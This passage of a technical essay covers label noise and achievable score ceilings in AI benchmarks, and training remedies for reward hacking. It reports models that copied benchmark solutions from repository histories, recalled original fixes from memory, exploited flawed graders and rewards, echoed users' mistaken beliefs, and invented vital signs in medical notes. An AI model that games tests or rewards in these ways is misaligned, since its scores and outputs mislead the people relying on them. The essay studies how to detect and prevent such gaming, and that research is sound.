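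Expert review before release doesn't guarantee an error-free answer key either. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

### Checking that a task has a solution

An answer key can look correct even if no one could reach its answers from the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that, for agents, correctness depends on the instructions, reference program, tests and software environment working together. An auditor who checks only the dataset can miss a conflict between them.

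The usual check is to run a known solution and confirm that it passes. Every SWE-bench task has a known solution because the tasks come from real fixes to open-source programs. But the programmers often wrote the tests for that particular fix. One task was to change how a tool draws diagrams, and its tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the instructions. The original fix passed, but a correct program with a different function name failed.

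In 2024, three experts checked each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, but such faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be passed honestly and all the others were sound, the highest score achievable honestly would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

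A reviewer who has seen only the instructions can better judge whether a task is solvable than one who already knows the answer. Low success rates can help the reviewer find suspicious tasks, but they can't show that a task is impossible.

### Scores above the ceiling

If a model scores above a well-founded ceiling, the developer has reason to check for gaming or contamination (test answers in the training data). One example is SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified.

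OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a coding benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated pipeline with human oversight judged 27.4% of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. If no broken task could be passed, the ceiling would be about 73% by the first estimate and 66% by the second, but the best model scored 80.3%.

Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass because their tests accepted incomplete work. The pipeline identified this as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Counting those tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 77% using the pipeline's figure, or 75% using the engineers'. The best model must then have passed at least 26 to 37 of the other broken tasks, and more if it failed any sound ones.

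It could have done so by guessing an unstated detail, remembering the original repair or finding it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after discovering that some models found and copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

The conclusion also depends on the audit. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an independent review of the whole set, put the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%. The ceiling would then be between 76% and 85%, so a score of 80.3% might not exceed it.

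Before attributing a score above the estimated ceiling to gaming, a developer should rule out two other explanations. The score may be high by chance, since the standard error of an 80% score on 500 items is 1.8 points. The estimated ceiling may also be too low, as with CIFAR-10H, where the annotators had seen lower-quality images.

A model can score below the ceiling and still be cheating. If it solves 60% of tasks honestly and cheats on another 15%, its score of 75% looks normal under a ceiling of 80%. Results on individual tasks can reveal more than the total. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best score was still below the rough ceiling of 84%, but GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called edit_only that the instructions didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the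 model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced the option. OpenAI then found that, for some tasks, every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or specific task details from memory.

The reward model that matched 78% of the wrong answer keys in Land and Bikel's audit stood out in the same way. A model that knows the right answer should score zero on questions where the key is certainly wrong, so even a modest score needs an explanation.

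### Errors that everyone shares

The main weakness of the statistical methods is that they estimate how well a model could predict the labels, whether or not the labels are right. In the earlier example, annotators always endorse the user's mistaken belief on 200 of 1,000 questions, so an honest model can match only 80% of the labels.

The annotators agree on every question, so their agreement implies a ceiling of 100%. Every soft label is 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of a question containing a mistaken belief is another such question, whose label is wrong in the same way. Loss can approach zero as larger models learn to echo the user. A target of 90% would pass a feasibility check, though a model could reach it only by sycophancy.

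FeeBee wouldn't expose the problem, because the noise it adds is random. Isotonic calibration wouldn't help either, since it adjusts the soft labels to fit ordinary labels that contain the same mistakes.

Ishida and colleagues used reviewers' scores to estimate a Bayes error of between 6.8% and 9.6% for decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2023. The data contain only scores and decisions, so the estimate measures how predictable the decisions were. Ushio and colleagues interpret such a figure as the rate at which an ideal reviewer would accept bad papers or reject good ones. But if reviewers and organisers all undervalued the same kind of paper, the decisions would be easier to predict and the estimated error would fall.

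An audit can detect shared errors only if the auditor doesn't share them. Choosing questions by model disagreement makes these errors harder to find. Land and Bikel's method leaves out the 8% of questions on which every language model gave the same answer. In most of these the models matched the key, so a mistake common to the key and all the models would go unnoticed. The medical audit included 60 random questions on which every model had matched the key. This is a useful safeguard, but finding no errors in those 60 would only rule out an error rate above about 5%.

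To estimate the honest ceiling, a developer can have independent experts answer a random sample of questions without seeing the answer key. If the key is wrong on 20 of 200 questions, its error rate is about 10%, give or take four points, and a model that answers every question correctly would score about 90%. If the highest achievable agreement with the key is 98%, a model could gain up to eight points by learning the annotators' mistakes.

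## Interventions that take the ceiling into account

If pressure beyond the ceiling causes gaming, removing that pressure should reduce gaming. Some earlier experiments tested a remedy by changing one thing and keeping the amount of training the same. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cured overconfident forecasts of random outcomes, and a stronger checker stopped a model from listing trains by name. Both remedies changed how training rewarded answers rather than lowering a target.

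### A floor under the training loss

A more direct test is to stop the training loss from falling too far. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, call their method flooding. The developer chooses a flood level b, and training minimises

|L − b| + b

instead of the loss L. Above b, this equals L and training proceeds as usual. Below b, the slope changes sign and each step pushes the loss back up, so it hovers around b.

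The researchers tested flooding on small artificial datasets with 1%, 5% or 10% of the labels flipped at random. They tried 51 flood levels from 0 to 0.50 and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. In the Sinusoid dataset, a fixed rule determines the true class, so the lowest possible expected log loss depends only on the flip rate η and equals −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). The other figures in the table are averages over ten runs.

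| Labels flipped | Lowest expected loss (nats) | Flood level chosen | Test accuracy without flooding | Test accuracy with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.05 | 94.6% | 94.7% |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.11 | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.25 | 78.5% | 85.8% |

As the noise increased, flooding helped more and the best flood level rose, though it stayed below the lowest expected loss. This supports the view that driving the training loss far below that minimum does harm. Early stopping prevented much of the same harm. At 10% noise and without flooding, early stopping raised accuracy from 78.5% to 83.9%. Using both gave 85.1%, about the same as flooding alone. On standard image datasets with no added noise, most gains from flooding were less than one percentage point.

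Flooding limits confidence more than it limits memorisation. In the rain example, the best possible expected loss is 0.5 nats, but a network can also reach a training loss of 0.5 by memorising every label and giving each a probability of about 61%. In the image experiments, the best flood level often left training accuracy at 100%.

The main drawback is that finding b takes a training run for each candidate value. A developer could narrow the search by estimating the lowest achievable loss from soft labels or a scaling law. That would help with random noise but not with predictable errors, such as annotators always endorsing the user's mistaken belief, because these don't raise the lowest achievable loss.

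### Paying for "I don't know"

A language model can also decline to answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else discourages this, because even a poor guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that such scoring helps explain why models still invent facts after training. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

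They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model's answer is right with probability c, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. The instructions would state t, because under a hidden penalty a cautious model might score best at one threshold and a bolder model at another.

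At a threshold of t = 0.75, a rain forecast that is right 80% of the time earns an average of 0.2 points. At t = 0.9, it loses an average of 1 point. An honest forecaster scores better by abstaining at the higher threshold, so it no longer has to guess when noise makes the outcome uncertain.

The rule can still reward gaming, because c in the formula is the chance that the grader accepts the answer, whether or not it is right. At t = 0.9, an exploit that passes 95% of the time earns 0.5 points on average. If a model's honest answers pass 80% of the time, its best honest option is to abstain and score 0. The exploit's advantage is therefore 0.5 points, compared with 0.15 under ordinary scoring.

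Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for benchmarks and did not train a model with it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a training reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which favours the same choices as t = 0.5. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.31 and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after training on correctness alone. The test prompt forbade abstaining, so these figures don't show whether the model had learned when to abstain. The researchers also warn that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions it could have learned to solve.

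Giving models an accepted way to fail can reduce gaming without any training. In ImpossibleBench, letting models stop and ask for help greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues mainly study a reward that also scores the model's stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the Brier score for q. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

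p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)².

The best q is therefore p. The reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward | Accuracy, Brier-based reward | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, Brier-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
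| Mathematics, after mathematics training | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

For the HotpotQA training, the researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the text often did not contain enough information to be sure of the answer. The model trained on correctness alone still gave confidences of 90% to 100% almost every time. Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. This is good evidence that a reward ignoring confidence can leave a model overconfident, with no change in the target.

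The extra reasoning about uncertainty lengthened the average HotpotQA response from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving out that reasoning at test time reduced the average to 113 tokens, with a calibration error of 0.09. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose error fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

The scoring rule matters when outcomes are random. In another test, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with zero confidence if it was unsure. With the Brier-based reward, it reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. When log loss replaced the Brier score, it answered −1 almost every time, which gave it 0% accuracy and a calibration error of zero.

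Log loss can outweigh the point for being right, so an honest answer has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns exactly 0. Random outcomes therefore made giving up on the task more rewarding than trying, but only under a badly designed reward. On HotpotQA, the log-loss version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy.

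The Brier-based reward corrects stated confidence but does not deter a reliable exploit. When stated confidence matches the pass rate, an exploit that passes 95% of the time earns 0.95² ≈ 0.90 on average, compared with 0.64 for honest answers that pass 80% of the time.

### Discounting disputed rewards

Another approach is to trust a reward less when it is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains five estimates of each action's value and also collects ratings from three simulated annotators. With the paper's standard settings, the agent chooses the action with the highest

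average value / (1 + σₘ + σₕ),

where σₘ is the standard deviation of the value estimates and σₕ that of the annotators' ratings. An action worth 4 with a total disagreement of 1 scores 2, so the agent would prefer an undisputed action worth 3.

Singha tested this in a grid world where the agent should walk to a goal worth 10 points. Traps along the way give 4 points but count against the true objective. On a 10 × 10 grid, trap visits fell from about 4,290 with a standard learning method to 274 with discounting.

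It is less clear how well the agent did the intended task. On a smaller grid, its average true return was −4.0. An agent would get that return by using all 40 steps, losing 0.1 on each, without entering the trap or reaching the goal. Singha reports that the agent does reach the goal, which is hard to reconcile with that return.

A further test added up to 30% noise to the annotations. Average safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for the standard methods but only from 0.3 to 0.4 with discounting. This is some evidence that noisy feedback can increase unwanted behaviour without any change in the target. However, Singha had designed the simulation so that disagreement marked the places to avoid, by making one annotator's ratings vary five times as much at traps as elsewhere.

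If noise were spread evenly over all actions, discounting would divide every value by the same number and leave the agent's choices unchanged. A bias that all annotators share would produce no disagreement, and so no discount. Correcting labels online has a similar weakness. Discounting also takes two to three times as much computation, and very strong discounting made the agent explore less and earn lower returns.

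### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Developers may also try to prevent gaming by keeping a model close to its original behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this can backfire. They first trained three copies of Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. A setting called β controlled how close each copy stayed to the original. They then trained the copies on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

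The damage measure adds up how far the reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the model's accuracy. It rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 for the most conservative copy, at β = 2.38.

Three unrelated results would come out in rising order one time in six, so the pattern could be chance. β also set the strength of a penalty in the second stage, so the first stage may not have caused the difference.

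Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training narrows the range of answers, making the model more likely to exploit errors in the reward models. But the range was almost the same for all three copies, and the paper's proof implies that it should widen as β rises. The more conservative copies' answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models' scores for those answers differed more from one another.

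The finding does not directly contradict Singha's. Discounting reduces trust in particular rewards during reinforcement learning, whereas a high β in DPO keeps the model near its starting point whether or not the later rewards are reliable. The experiment did not vary label noise, so it provides little evidence about training above a noise ceiling. Still, the finding is a reason to test conservative training before relying on it.

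### Finding the answers that a judge overrates

When the judge is biased, a developer can correct it with a few expert labels. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask in *How to post-train on a surrogate* which answers the experts should label. The judge may score only a few of the original model's answers wrongly, but optimisation can make those answers common. If a wrong answer has a probability of 3% and the judge gives it 1 point more than the right one, optimisation at a strength of 4 multiplies its odds by e⁴ ≈ 55 and raises its probability to about 63%.

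Envelope sampling starts from the answers a model would give after optimisation against the uncorrected judge, then gives extra weight to the rarer ones. Under certain assumptions about how far the judge is from the truth, this method minimises an upper bound on how much worse the final model is than one trained on the true reward.

The researchers tested the method on trivia questions where the user had stated a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. They calculated the effect of optimisation exactly instead of training the model. For each labelled answer, they replaced the judge's score with the true score, and they averaged the results over 512 random draws of labels.

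| Labels used to correct the judge | Error rate after optimisation |
|---|---|
| None | 37.7% |
| 58 different answers, ordinary sampling | 36.9% |
| 58 different answers, envelope sampling | 19.4% |
| 256 draws, ordinary sampling | above 33% |
| 256 draws, envelope sampling | 2.1% |

The 58 well-chosen labels halved the error caused by the biased judge but left the model's error rate about six times as high as the 3.1% measured before optimisation. They covered half of the 116 possible answers, far more than a developer could label in practice. Collecting all 116 took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with ordinary sampling.

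The optimisation was equally strong in every row, so the differences come from the judge's remaining mistakes. With enough corrections, strong optimisation brought the error below its starting level. In this case, the bias in the reward caused the sycophancy, and optimisation amplified it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for an expert and labelled eight notes, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with the revised judge, using three random seeds.

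With eight notes from ordinary sampling, the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8%, and the quality score from GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With eight notes from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0% and the quality score rose to 0.658.

Envelope sampling addresses bias in the judge, but random noise in the expert labels would make the corrections less reliable. It requires both a version of the model optimised against the flawed judge and experts who don't share the judge's bias.
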